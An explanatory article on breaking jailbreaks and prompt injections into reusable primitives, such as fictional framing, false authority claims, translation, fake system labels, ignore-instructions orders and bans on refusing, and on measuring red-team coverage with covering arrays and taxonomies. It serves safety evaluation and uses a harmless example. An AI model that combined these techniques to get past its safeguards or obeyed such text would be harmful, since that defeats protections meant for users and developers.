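# Decomposing Jailbreaks into Primitives to Measure Red-Team Coverage

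## Jailbreaks, their reusable parts and what coverage means

A jailbreak is an input designed to make an AI model comply with a request that its safeguards should refuse. The models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Attackers usually build a jailbreak from several techniques, such as a role-play framing or a text encoding, and the same techniques appear in other attacks. In principle, testers can therefore list the techniques and measure what share of the list a security test tried. This measure is usually called coverage, but testers use the word in several senses, and a test can score high in one sense and low in another.

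### Safeguards, red teams and two kinds of attack

Safeguards are measures that developers put in and around a model to prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, partly through adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and teach the model to handle them. Developers can also surround the model with filters, which screen what users send and what the model writes back, and monitors, which watch usage for signs of misuse. All of these safeguards sometimes fail, so developers layer them, which is known as defence-in-depth. Layering gives attackers a reason to combine techniques, because one part of an attack may get a request past an input filter while another gets the model to answer it.

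A red team attacks a system on behalf of its owner or an evaluator to find weaknesses. It can consist of people, programs or both, and many red teams now use one language model to write attacks on another. An attack is static if it is fixed in advance, and dynamic if the attacker revises it in response to the target's answers. Red teaming began largely as a way to find examples, since a single harmful answer proves that a failure can happen. Evaluators increasingly also use it to produce numbers for comparing models, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*.

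People often say "prompt injection" when they mean "jailbreak", as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) complained. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak by its target, the model's own safety training, and a prompt injection by its mechanism. In an injection, attacker text overrides the instructions of an application or its user because the model fails to separate instructions it should trust from text it should only read. The attacker often hides that text in an email or a web page. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection, since the answer breaks no rules but the shop's. If someone coaxes forbidden content out of a model with no application around it, there are no instructions to override, so the attack is only a jailbreak. An attack would be both if hidden text on a web page got a browsing assistant to write weapon instructions.

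Research on jailbreaks therefore applies partly to prompt injections, and vice versa. For instance, personas and refusal suppression come from jailbreak research and also appear in injections. However, many injection tests count an attack as successful when an AI agent takes an action, such as sending a link to the wrong person, and a model's safeguards for actions may differ from those for answers.

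### One attack in three parts

A harmless example shows the structure. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal how a detective novel ends, and an attacker wants the ending of a particular one. The attacker writes a scene in which two characters discuss the book, leaving a gap where one of them names the culprit. The attacker then claims to be the novel's editor and translates the whole message into Welsh.

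Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call each of these three techniques a primitive in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI. The scene is a "core strategy" because it carries the attacker's request and could be used as an attack by itself. The claim to be the editor is an "augmentation" because it contains no request and only supports the one in the scene. The translation is a "transformation" because it changes the form of the text. Timm and colleagues also allow for follow-ups, which are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first reply.

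A composite combines two or more primitives. It specifies which primitives are present and how they fit together, but not details such as the scene, the claimed authority or the language. Once the attacker has fixed every detail, the result is a variant, and only a variant can be run and scored. A composite with four possible scenes, three claimed authorities and five languages has 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 variants.

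The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a compliant answer. Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *H4RM3L*, define it with some care, because they separate an attack from a prompt. An attack *p* is a function that takes any request *x* and returns a finished prompt *p*(*x*). Its success rate is

ASR(*p*) = E[*H*(*x*, LM(*p*(*x*)))],

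where LM(*p*(*x*)) is the model's response, *H* is 1 if a judge finds that response harmful and 0 if not, and E is the average over requests drawn from some distribution. If one variant of the detective attack, applied to twenty novels, gets nine endings out of the model, its success rate is 45%. The judge is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. The one that Doumbouya and colleagues used was right 78% of the time against a consensus of human annotators, where individual humans were right 93% of the time.

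A universal jailbreak is an attack that works on most requests in a domain. Studies set different thresholds for "most". Timm and colleagues require a success rate above 75% in at least one of the domains they test, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

### Why the number of prompts is not coverage

Suppose a red team reports that it tried ten thousand prompts on the detective-novel model, and that all of them reworded the scene with the gap. The team has tested one technique, fictional framing, very thoroughly, but it has learned nothing about how the model responds to false authority or translation.

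Several red-teamers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) noted that coverage without diversity risks redundancy, since many prompts may differ by only a few words. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) discard a successful prompt if it shares too many pairs of adjacent words with an earlier one, reasoning that small edits reveal no new risk. This removes near-copies but doesn't guarantee a variety of techniques, because two prompts may share almost no wording and still rely on the same fictional frame.

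Repeating a prompt can raise the success rate without any new technique, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same prompt can fail once and succeed later. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that if a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each try, and the evaluator counts the request as broken when any try succeeds, 392 tries give a success rate of 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, fifty times each with no jailbreak technique. At a setting that makes the model's word choices highly random, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the judge scored as a success. Many of those requests were mild, which inflates the figure, but the result still shows that a high success rate doesn't prove an attack was clever or varied.

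Prompt injection provides a more direct demonstration. In *AutoPI* (2026), Damianakis and Psounis ran two automated searches against the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B, on a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, with up to 529 attempts per scenario in each search. One search kept reworking a strong ready-made attack and broke 67.0% of the scenarios. The other went through a catalogue of 34 techniques, refined whatever failed, and broke 42.9%. But the first search's successful attacks used only 20 of the 34 techniques, while the second's used 31. These counts depend on a language model's labels for the successful attacks, and each scenario ended at its first success, so a technique may be missing only because another succeeded before it was tried. Even so, a developer who saw only the first search would have no evidence that the other 14 techniques could break the model.

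The gap matters because an attacker needs only one technique that works. If *R*(*c*) is the share of scenarios in which a model survives the best attacker limited to techniques of class *c*, the model's real robustness is the lowest *R*(*c*) over all classes. A test that tries only some of the classes finds the lowest value among those, which is at least as high as the true minimum. Leaving out the weakest class therefore makes the model look safer than it is. Damianakis and Psounis illustrate this with figures from Google DeepMind. Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique, disguising planted text as a turn of the conversation. The general attacker was also free to use that technique, but evidently did not use it enough.

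### Four meanings of coverage

The red team with its ten thousand scenes could still publish an impressive coverage figure by counting topics. If it tried the scene on novels of every subgenre, it covered all the topics, but only one of the three techniques in the example and none of the three possible pairs of techniques. It could not examine what happened inside the model without access to the model's internals.

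Automated red-teaming studies often measure coverage by topic. Hu and colleagues combine 14 categories of harmful content with eight languages to get 112 cells, and count a cell as covered when more than a tenth of 10,000 generated prompts are both successful and distinct. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) simply counts how many of six threat categories contain a failure triggered by the system. These scores matter to a developer who must show that no area of harm went unexamined, but they barely measure the variety of attack methods. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a single very effective strategy can maximise their coverage score while reducing diversity.

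Technique coverage replaces the list of harms with a catalogue of attack methods. Damianakis and Psounis define it as the fraction of catalogued techniques that produce at least one successful injection. Because only successes count, the score falls when the developer strengthens the model, even if the red team repeats the same attacks. Hu and colleagues note the same ambiguity in their own measure, where a high score may reflect a better red team or a less safe model. A red team that wants to state what it has tested needs to count all attempts and report the successes separately.

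A set of tests can get a perfect technique score without covering combinations of techniques. *AutoPI* specified one technique at a time in its search, though it counted three in the typical hand-curated injection template. Combination coverage measures which techniques were used together in a test. Full coverage is difficult because there are so many possible combinations. Timm and colleagues work with 67 primitives, and more than 10⁸ variants remain even after they rule out invalid mixtures and allow at most one transformation per attack. The 67 primitives form only 2,211 pairs, including some that the rules exclude, and one test can contain several pairs. Covering arrays use this overlap to include every pair or every triple in a compact set of tests.

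The remaining sense of coverage concerns the model rather than the attack. A tester may count the kinds of behaviour that the tests bring out, or the internal states that they reach. The classic measure of internal states is neuron coverage, which is adapted from the software-testing practice of checking how much of a program the tests have run. A neuron is one of the model's small computing units, and it counts as covered if its output passes a chosen threshold on at least one test input. Neuron coverage does carry some signal, since *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it differs significantly between jailbreak queries and ordinary ones. However, it has been a poor guide to finding failures. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven criteria on five language models and found that inputs which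 caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. The criteria tracked the diversity of a test set much better, so most of the added coverage seems to come from inputs being new rather than dangerous. Measuring neuron coverage also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

From here on, coverage means the coverage of techniques and of their combinations.

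### From combined attacks to a countable space

Interest in combining jailbreak techniques goes back to 2023, when *Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues, examined why safety training fails and reported that techniques could succeed together even when each failed alone. A year later, Doumbouya and colleagues built on this observation with *h4rm3l*, a notation that represents an attack as a short program made of primitives, so that a computer can search combinations automatically.

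Once attacks are broken into parts, a red team can publish the fraction of techniques, or of pairs of techniques, that it has tried. The value of this fraction depends on which parts are counted in the denominator. Timm and colleagues count 67 primitives and Damianakis and Psounis count 34 techniques, and these are only two of many rival catalogues, so "90% covered" can describe quite different amounts of testing. The value also depends on whether tests that cover more combinations find more failures, which is an empirical question. The fraction also excludes any attacks missing from the catalogue. Timm and colleagues say theirs is not exhaustive, and they leave out dynamic attacks altogether, although they consider these particularly effective against the most robust models.

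## Theory: covering combinations without testing them all

A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of a chosen size, such as every pair of techniques, at least once. Software engineers use covering arrays to test programs with too many combinations of settings to test them all. The method works well if most failures are caused by a combination of only a few settings. Studies of ordinary software mostly support that assumption, but language models differ in ways that weaken it.

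### A worked example

A factor is a property that varies between tests, and a level is one of its possible values. Suppose the red team attacking the detective-novel model varies four factors: the scene, the claimed authority, the language and the follow-up message. Each factor has three levels, with "none" counting as a level for the authority and the follow-up, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations.

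A pair is a level of one factor together with a level of another, such as "editor" and "Welsh". There are six ways to choose two factors and nine pairs of levels for each choice, which makes 54 pairs. One test contains six of them, so nine tests can cover all 54 only if no pair ever repeats. These nine manage it:

| Test | Scene | Authority | Language | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | book club | none | English | none |
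| 2 | book club | editor | Welsh | reminder |
| 3 | book club | librarian | Latin | complaint |
| 4 | radio quiz | none | Welsh | complaint |
| 5 | radio quiz | editor | Latin | none |
| 6 | radio quiz | librarian | English | reminder |
| 7 | courtroom | none | Latin | reminder |
| 8 | courtroom | editor | English | complaint |
| 9 | courtroom | librarian | Welsh | none |

To build the table arithmetically, we number each factor's levels 0, 1 and 2 in the order they first appear in it. The first two columns list all nine pairs of scene and authority. The language number is the remainder when the sum of the scene and authority numbers is divided by 3, and the follow-up number is the remainder when the sum of the scene and language numbers is divided by 3.

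The same nine tests cover only a third of the triples. There are four ways to choose three factors and 27 triples for each choice, which makes 108 triples. Each test contains four triples, and no two tests share a triple, because no two share a pair, so the nine tests cover 36. For example, the book club and the editor appear together only in test 2, which is in Welsh. If the model gives away the ending only when an editor asks about the book club in Latin, the red team will not find out.

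Covering every triple takes 27 tests. The red team runs all 27 combinations of scene, authority and language. For each one, it adds the three level numbers, divides by 3, and uses the remainder as the follow-up's level number. Any three of the four levels then determine the fourth, so each of the 108 triples appears exactly once.

The *t*-way coverage of a set of tests is the share of all possible level combinations of any *t* factors that appear in at least one test. The nine tests have 100% two-way coverage, 33% three-way coverage and 11% four-way coverage. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a stricter measure, which counts a set of *t* factors as covered only if all of its level combinations appear. In the guide's example, four tests of four on-off switches cover 19 of the 24 possible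 pairs of settings, or 79%, but all four combinations of settings appear for only two of the six pairs of switches, or 33%. By the stricter measure, the nine tests above have zero three-way coverage. A red team that publishes a coverage percentage needs to say which measure it used.

### How the number of tests grows

Covering every pair takes at least as many tests as the product of the two largest factor sizes, because each test contains only one pair of levels from those two factors. In the example this minimum is 3 × 3 = 9, so no smaller array exists. Larger systems often need slightly more than the minimum. *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* (Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues, 2012) describes a system with 172,800 combinations of nine factors, of which three have three levels, four have four and two have five. The minimum for pairs is 5 × 5 = 25, and a known array has 29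 tests.

The nine-test array is also an orthogonal array, meaning every pair appears equally often. Testers borrowed orthogonal arrays from the design of scientific experiments. Many mixtures of factor sizes have no orthogonal array, and Kacker and colleagues give the example of four two-level factors and one three-level factor. A covering array only requires each pair to appear at least once, and six tests are enough for that system.

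The size of a *t*-way array grows much faster with *t* than with the number of factors. For *n* factors with *v* levels each, it is roughly proportional to *v*^*t* × log *n*. In their guide, Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a control panel with 34 on-off switches, which has about 17 billion settings. An array of 33 tests covers every triple, and one of 85 covers every combination of four. These arrays can be so small because each test covers 5,984 triples and 46,376 combinations of four.

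For pairs of two-level factors, mathematicians know the exact minimum. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give it as the smallest *N* for which

*k* ≤ C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉),

where *k* is the number of factors, C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Five tests are enough for four factors, because C(4, 3) = 4. Six tests are enough for ten factors, because C(5, 3) = 10, although ten factors have 1,024 combinations.

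If a tester treats each of the 67 primitives catalogued by Timm and colleagues as a switch that is on or off, this formula gives a minimum of ten tests, because C(9, 5) = 126 is at least 67 and C(8, 5) = 56 is not. But the standard construction turns each primitive on in five of the ten tests, so an average test would contain more than thirty primitives, and one would contain all 67. No model could make sense of such a prompt, and no attacker would write it. If an attack can hold at most four primitives, it contains at most six pairs, so covering all 2,211 pairs would take at least 369 tests. That is still a small number next to the more than 10⁸ variants, but it is far more than the ten tests the formula gives.

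### Constraints and ordering

Some levels cannot be combined. Kacker and colleagues give the example of Internet Explorer, which does not run on Linux, and experiments on pairs of jailbreaking techniques have found that these can conflict too. Testers call a rule that forbids a combination a constraint. They remove the forbidden combinations from the total before calculating coverage, and they need an array that avoids them.

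Deleting impossible tests from an existing array can leave other pairs untested. Suppose the red team decides that a librarian would never write in Latin. Test 3 is then impossible, but it was the only test of five other pairs, such as the book club with the complaint. Two new tests can replace it. One combines the librarian, the book club, English and the complaint. The other has no claimed authority but keeps the book club, Latin and the complaint. The array now has ten tests, which cover all 53 remaining pairs.

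Constraints don't always increase the number of tests needed. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a constraint rules out two of 36 combinations, and nine tests still cover every valid pair. But constraints make the smallest array much harder to find. Serra and colleagues explain that forbidden pairs make the problem NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Most tools therefore look for a small array without proving it is the smallest.

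Testers can avoid some constraints by making mutually exclusive options levels of the same factor, since each test uses only one level per factor. For example, Timm and colleagues allow at most one transformation per attack, so a tester could make all the transformations levels of a single factor. However, large factors require many tests. With twenty transformations and fifteen core strategies, covering every pairing of a transformation with a strategy would take at least 300 tests.

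Ordinary covering arrays also ignore order, which can matter in a jailbreak. Translating a message and then encoding it gives a different text from encoding it first, and a claim of authority may work differently before and after the request. A sequence covering array is a set of orderings, each used as one test, that together put every *t* events in every possible order, with other events allowed in between. For *t* = 2, two tests are always enough, one with the events in any order and one with that order reversed. For *t* = 3, Kuhn and colleagues cover four events with six tests and ten with 14, although ten events have 3,628,800 possible orders.

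They also describe a real use, testing a system in which operators booted a laptop, opened an application, ran a scan and connected five devices. These eight steps can be ordered in 40,320 ways, of which around 7,000 were valid and not redundant, and the testers ran 19. Because such an array places every event in every test, a red team could use it for a handful of messages or transformations but not for a catalogue of 67 primitives.

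### Evidence from software failures

A *t*-way array is certain to trigger a failure only if the failure depends on *t* or fewer factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) state in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that if every fault in a system can be triggered by some combination of *n* or fewer factors, testing every combination of *n* levels is effectively as good as testing everything. Their claim assumes that the factors have few levels and that the software does not depend on complex sequences of events.

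To learn how large *n* must be, they examined 329 error reports from a large data system under development at NASA and compared the result with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The later NIST guide added figures for network security software and for TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance module. The table shows the percentage of failures triggered by *n* or fewer factors.

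| System | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

No failure in these six systems needed more than six factors, and Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) wrote that no fault needing seven had yet appeared. Security flaws may involve even fewer factors. Among 3,045 publicly reported denial-of-service vulnerabilities, Kuhn and colleagues found that one factor was enough for 93% and two were enough for 99%. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule on its web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, but cautions that there is no guarantee of finding all defects.

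Pairwise testing is weaker than its popularity suggests. Depending on the system, full pairwise coverage would have missed between 3% and 47% of the failures in the table. Some of these figures are uncertain. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the factors. Kuhn notes in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* that the TCAS failures came from errors researchers had planted. The natural failures include only those that somebody noticed, so a fault that needs eight rare conditions could remain in a product for years without entering the data.

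*An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) contradicts this pattern. It tested covering arrays on industrial train-control software with injected faults. Pairwise arrays detected 52% of the faults on average, three-way arrays 57% and four-way arrays 60%. Increasing *t* helped only a little, so covering too few factors at once may not have been the main reason the arrays missed faults. The study suggests that timing might matter, because such software responds to when inputs arrive as well as to their values.

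Coverage seems to be useful for comparing sets of tests. Qin and colleagues examined 295,624 test sets for eight open-source projects and concluded that the share of level combinations a set covered was a valid predictor of how many faults it would detect.

### Why language models may not fit the pattern

Kuhn and colleagues suggest that complex failures may be rare because most branches in a program check very few variables. A branch is a point where the program chooses what to do next based on a condition, such as "if the pressure is below 10". In a sample of 7,685 branching conditions from aircraft software, 74% contained one variable and 94% contained at most two. This explanation is incomplete even for software, since most of the observed failures involved more variables than the branches did.

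This reasoning barely applies to a language model, because nobody wrote a branch that determines when the model refuses. Refusal depends on arithmetic on billions of learned numbers, where many weak influences can add up. Six techniques could each make refusal slightly less likely but jailbreak the model only when all six are present, even though every pair and every triple seems to fail.

This is a reason to record success rates instead of only pass or fail. If the six influences add up, smaller combinations should raise the success rate a little, and a red team that runs enough trials can notice the trend. But *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, points out that covering arrays are designed for coverage and do not model how combinations affect behaviour. To predict the effect of all six techniques, a red team would need to fit a statistical model to the results, and that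 model would still miss an effect that appears only when the sixth technique is added.

Researchers who applied covering arrays to neural networks before current chatbots were similarly cautious. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues used the arrays to choose scenarios for a simulated self-driving car. They noted that a fault might require a combination of more than *t* factors, and they combined the arrays with an automated search for dangerous situations.

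### Failures that happen only sometimes

Covering a combination once is enough if the combination always causes a failure. A jailbreak may succeed on only a small share of requests. If each independent trial succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* trials all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a red team needs

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

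For a combination that succeeds on 5% of requests, this gives *n* ≥ 58.4, so 59 trials. A 20% success rate requires 14 trials, and a 1% rate requires 299. At 59 trials per test, the nine-test array takes 9 × 59 = 531 trials. Even if all 59 trials of a combination fail, the red team can only conclude that its success rate is probably below 5%.

The trials also have to be independent, which here means using a different novel each time. A 5% success rate could mean that the model reveals any novel's ending one time in twenty, or that it always reveals the ending of one novel in twenty and never reveals the others. Using different novels can detect both weaknesses, whereas asking about the same novel 59 times would probably miss the second.

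Common advice on repetition calls for far fewer than 59 trials. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) finds that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe, and recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. Those numbers may be enough to label a prompt by its usual outcome, but three trials have only a 14% chance of exposing a combination that works 5% of the time, and ten have a 40% chance.

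Repetition creates two problems. First, some requests succeed after enough tries with no technique, as Chouldechova and colleagues found at a high randomness setting. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports the same effect at an ordinary setting, where about 42% of 50 unmodified requests succeeded at least once in 100 tries. A red team therefore needs to run the unmodified requests equally often, or it will credit a pair of techniques with successes that would have happened anyway. Second, the judge's mistakes accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of refusals as successes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 59 refusals is 70%, so somebody has to check the apparent successes.

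Repeating the same nine tests is also a poor way to spend 531 trials. In the 27-test array each pair appears in three different tests, so running each test 20 times gives every pair 60 trials, for a total of 540. Running all 81 combinations seven times gives every pair 63 trials, for a total of 567. In an example this small, the need for repetition almost wipes out the saving from a covering array, and the red team gets every triple, or even every combination, for nearly the same price. (The 95% figure then holds only if the pair's success rate stays near 5% whatever accompanies it.)

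With more factors, the red team can't run every combination, but it can use several different arrays instead of repeating one. Each array covers every pair, and a given pair appears alongside different levels each time. Wan and Wang (2026) built 64 different pairwise arrays for a similar reason in *M3-Test*, a study of models that answer questions about images. The results of a single array depend partly on which larger combinations it happens to include.

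A red team can also estimate how often rare successes would occur from a small number of trials. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes SABER, a method by Feng and colleagues that fits a probability distribution to those trials and extrapolates. From 100 samples, it can predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The prediction depends on the assumed distribution being right for the rarest successes.

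### Masking

A test may contain a pair of levels without testing that pair. Yilmaz, Fouché and colleagues, in *Moving Forward with Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the example of a program's help option, which displays a menu and exits before any other option has an effect. When one part of a test stops the others from having an effect, testers say that it masks them.

This can happen in many ways with jailbreaks. Suppose an input filter blocks every message from someone who claims to be an editor. Tests 2, 5 and 8 then never reach the model. They contain 18 of the 54 pairs, so the two-way coverage of the model is 67% rather than 100%. Half of the lost pairs don't involve the editor claim. For example, the red team would believe it had tried the book club in Welsh, when that combination never reached the model. An encoding that the model cannot read, or a technique so strong that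 it succeeds regardless of what accompanies it, would have the same effect.

*Reducing masking effects in combinatorial interaction testing* (Yılmaz, Dumlu and colleagues, 2014) addresses masking by using the results of each round of tests to choose the next. After each round, the process checks for signs of masking, estimates the cause, and generates new tests that contain the masked combinations without the suspected cause. On two widely used open-source systems, Yılmaz and colleagues found that masking occurs in practice and that the process was an efficient way around it. In the example, the red team would rerun tests 2, 5 and 8 with no claimed authority, and these three extra tests would restore the nine pairs that don't involve the editor.

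Another remedy is to start with an error locating array, a covering array with enough overlap to identify which combination caused a failure. Yilmaz and colleagues explain that a three-way covering array is enough to locate a single faulty pair if every factor has a "safe" level that is not part of any fault. In a jailbreak test, levels such as "none" or plain English could serve as the safe ones. The red team could then use the 27-test array to trace a failure to one pair, provided that pair failed consistently. If attack success rates were low, the team would need to repeat the tests many times before it could trust the pattern.

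Neither remedy can separate parts that always appear together. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) formally defines this problem as masking. A set of combinations masks a combination *T* outside the set if every valid test that contains *T* also contains a member of the set. If the rules allowed the editor to appear only in the courtroom, no valid test could distinguish a weakness to the editor from a weakness to the editor in the courtroom. The red team would have to relax the rule or report the two possibilities together.

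### The choice of factors

A covering array guarantees coverage only of the factors and levels on the tester's list, so the same tests can look complete or sparse depending on how the tester draws up that list. Wan and Wang changed images in five ways and questions in five ways, each at four strengths. If a tester treats the changed image as one factor and the changed question as another, each factor has 20 levels, and full pairwise coverage takes 400 tests. If the tester instead treats the type and strength of each change as separate factors, there are four factors, and 25 tests are enough. Both approaches give 100% pairwise coverage, but the 25-test sets missed many of the failures that the 400-test set found.

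The levels involve a similar choice. Software testers divide a continuous input into ranges and assume that any value in a range is as good a test as another. Kuhn and colleagues advise keeping to about eight or ten values per factor. For a number such as the time of day, the program's specification often shows where the boundaries lie, but a level such as "book club scene" has no such specification. Two book club scenes may differ in length, tone and plot, and one may work where the other fails. A red team can reduce the risk of relying on an unrepresentative scene by writing a new one for each repetition.

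When a tester suspects that certain factors interact closely, a mixed-strength array can cover larger combinations of those factors and only pairs for the rest. ACTS, a free tool from NIST, can cover every pair among ten factors and every combination of a chosen four. The stronger coverage sometimes requires no extra tests. An array of 27 tests can cover every pair among up to thirteen three-level factors, along with every triple of scene, authority and language. The red team could therefore add nine factors to its original four and still run only 27 tests.

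Mixed strengths still depend on the tester guessing correctly which factors belong together, and they don't help when a factor is missing from the list. Kacker and colleagues warn that testing may not reveal faults involving factors or settings that nobody chose. If flattery would get the ending out of the model but the red team never listed it as a factor, the array could cover every pair and triple without including a prompt that uses flattery.

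## Surveys of known attacks: competing ways to divide them into parts

A red team can only cover the techniques on its list, and most lists start from published attacks. Researchers who survey those attacks disagree about where one technique ends and the next begins, and about how to treat an attack that uses several. Their choices determine what a red team counts when it measures coverage.

### Attack catalogues in computer security

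Computer security had catalogues of attacks long before chatbot jailbreaks appeared. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has published the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) since 2007. Each entry describes a recurring way of attacking software, what the attacker needs for it, and which weaknesses it exploits. MITRE's better-known catalogue, ATT&CK, is based on what real intruders have done. It is a matrix whose columns are tactics, meaning an intruder's immediate goals, such as getting into a network or stealing data. Each column lists techniques for achieving that goal, such as phishing. A procedure is one specific use of a technique, such as emailing a particular fake invoice with a malicious attachment.

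Security teams show their coverage on MITRE's ATT&CK matrix by colouring in each technique they have tested or can detect, and the blank cells suggest where to work next. MITRE provides a free tool for this, the ATT&CK Navigator.

Practitioners often object that testing one procedure does not cover a technique. A mail filter that stops one fake invoice may let through another with different wording, yet that single test is enough to mark "phishing" as tested on a coverage chart. The chart also doesn't show how many other procedures there are, and nobody has a complete list of them.

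MITRE later applied the same format to attacks on AI systems in a catalogue called ATLAS. When MITRE added language models in 2023, it listed "LLM Jailbreak" as a single technique, so a red team could have coloured it in after one role-play prompt. Damianakis and Psounis found that the August 2026 edition still mixes how an attack is worded with how it reaches the model and what the attacker wants. Anyone who wants to count combinations of techniques needs a finer list. Such a list weakens the practitioners' objection but doesn't answer it, since an attacker can word any entry in countless ways. Charts would be more useful if they showed how many different procedures were tried and how many succeeded, instead of a single colour.

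### One place for each attack

MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, devoted one release of its jailbreak project to a taxonomy and included no model scores. The taxonomy is a tree with four families, eight categories and 17 leaves. Each attack is assigned to exactly one leaf based on its mechanism (how the prompt manipulates the model) rather than the harm the attacker is after. The families are Perturbation (small edits that keep the meaning), Encoding Abuse (codes and unusual formats), Overt Carriers (open devices such as role-play or an order to ignore the rules), and Composition & Ordering (the arrangement of pieces within a prompt).

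Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) built the tree in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* by searching the literature from 2015 to 2025 and public collections of attacks, drafting a tree from existing taxonomies, and trying to place real attacks in it. When an attack fitted two leaves or none, they tightened the definitions, and if that failed, they split or merged leaves. They stopped once every leaf had at least one real attack and every attack had exactly one leaf. However, they left out prompts that combine techniques without a clearly dominant one, so the one-leaf rule was not tested on the attacks most likely to break it.

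The consortium then used the tree to choose attacks for a benchmark. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) implemented twelve attacks, with at least one leaf from each of the eight categories. They claim only category-level coverage, which is 100%. With one leaf each, the twelve attacks can cover at most 12 of the 17 leaves, or 71%.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Palo Alto Networks, is much larger in scale. The team used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers, then merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 groups. After dropping 161 groups that were out of scope or not attacks, they sorted the rest into a tree with 507 leaves. Of these leaves, 106 are empty because they stand for attacks that the team knew of from elsewhere or thought possible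 but that no paper in the collection mentions, such as an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation. Every leaf in the MLCommons tree needs a real example, so that tree cannot show where the literature has gaps.

Iyer and colleagues also assign every leaf to one cell of a matrix. The four rows are the attacker's goals: bypassing safety training, hijacking tools, stealing information and disrupting the service. The six columns are techniques, grouped by the defence that would stop them. For example, an attack belongs under Obfuscation if a model that could decode every kind of text would resist it, and under Persuasion if safety training that withstood social manipulation would stop it. The other columns are Instructional, Cross-Modal (images and audio), Indirect Injection and Model Internals.

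Many of the 507 leaves are not primitives. Seventy-seven are methods for finding attacks, such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated search for a string of apparently meaningless characters that makes a model comply. Sixty leaves, including some of those search methods, are catch-alls in practice, each holding at least ten different attacks. The largest, for altered images, holds 126, so a red team could count it as covered after trying only one of them. Composites are barely represented, with only one of the 316 jailbreaking leaves set aside for hybrid attacks.

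A common compromise is to give combined attacks their own category. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks into three groups by the training weakness they exploit, and adds a fourth, "mixed attacks", for those that exploit at least two. This fourth group doesn't distinguish between the four possible combinations (three different pairs, or all three together).

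### Several labels for one attack

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) sorted techniques by level of language, from spelling up to social context, and pointed out that a single attack often combines several techniques. Damianakis and Psounis base PIAtlas, their October 2026 taxonomy of prompt injections, on this observation. They label pieces of text rather than whole attacks, so one attack can have any number of labels.

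They did not start by sorting known attacks. Instead, they held the attacker's request fixed and asked what else in the text could change. They found six things, and each became a class:

| Class | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the instruction itself | an order to ignore earlier instructions |
| Structural spoofing | the apparent source | a fake system label |
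| Obfuscation | how readable the text is | a cipher |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply | a claim to be the boss |
| Scenario framing | the situation | a fictional world |
| Output coercion | the form of the response | a ban on refusing |

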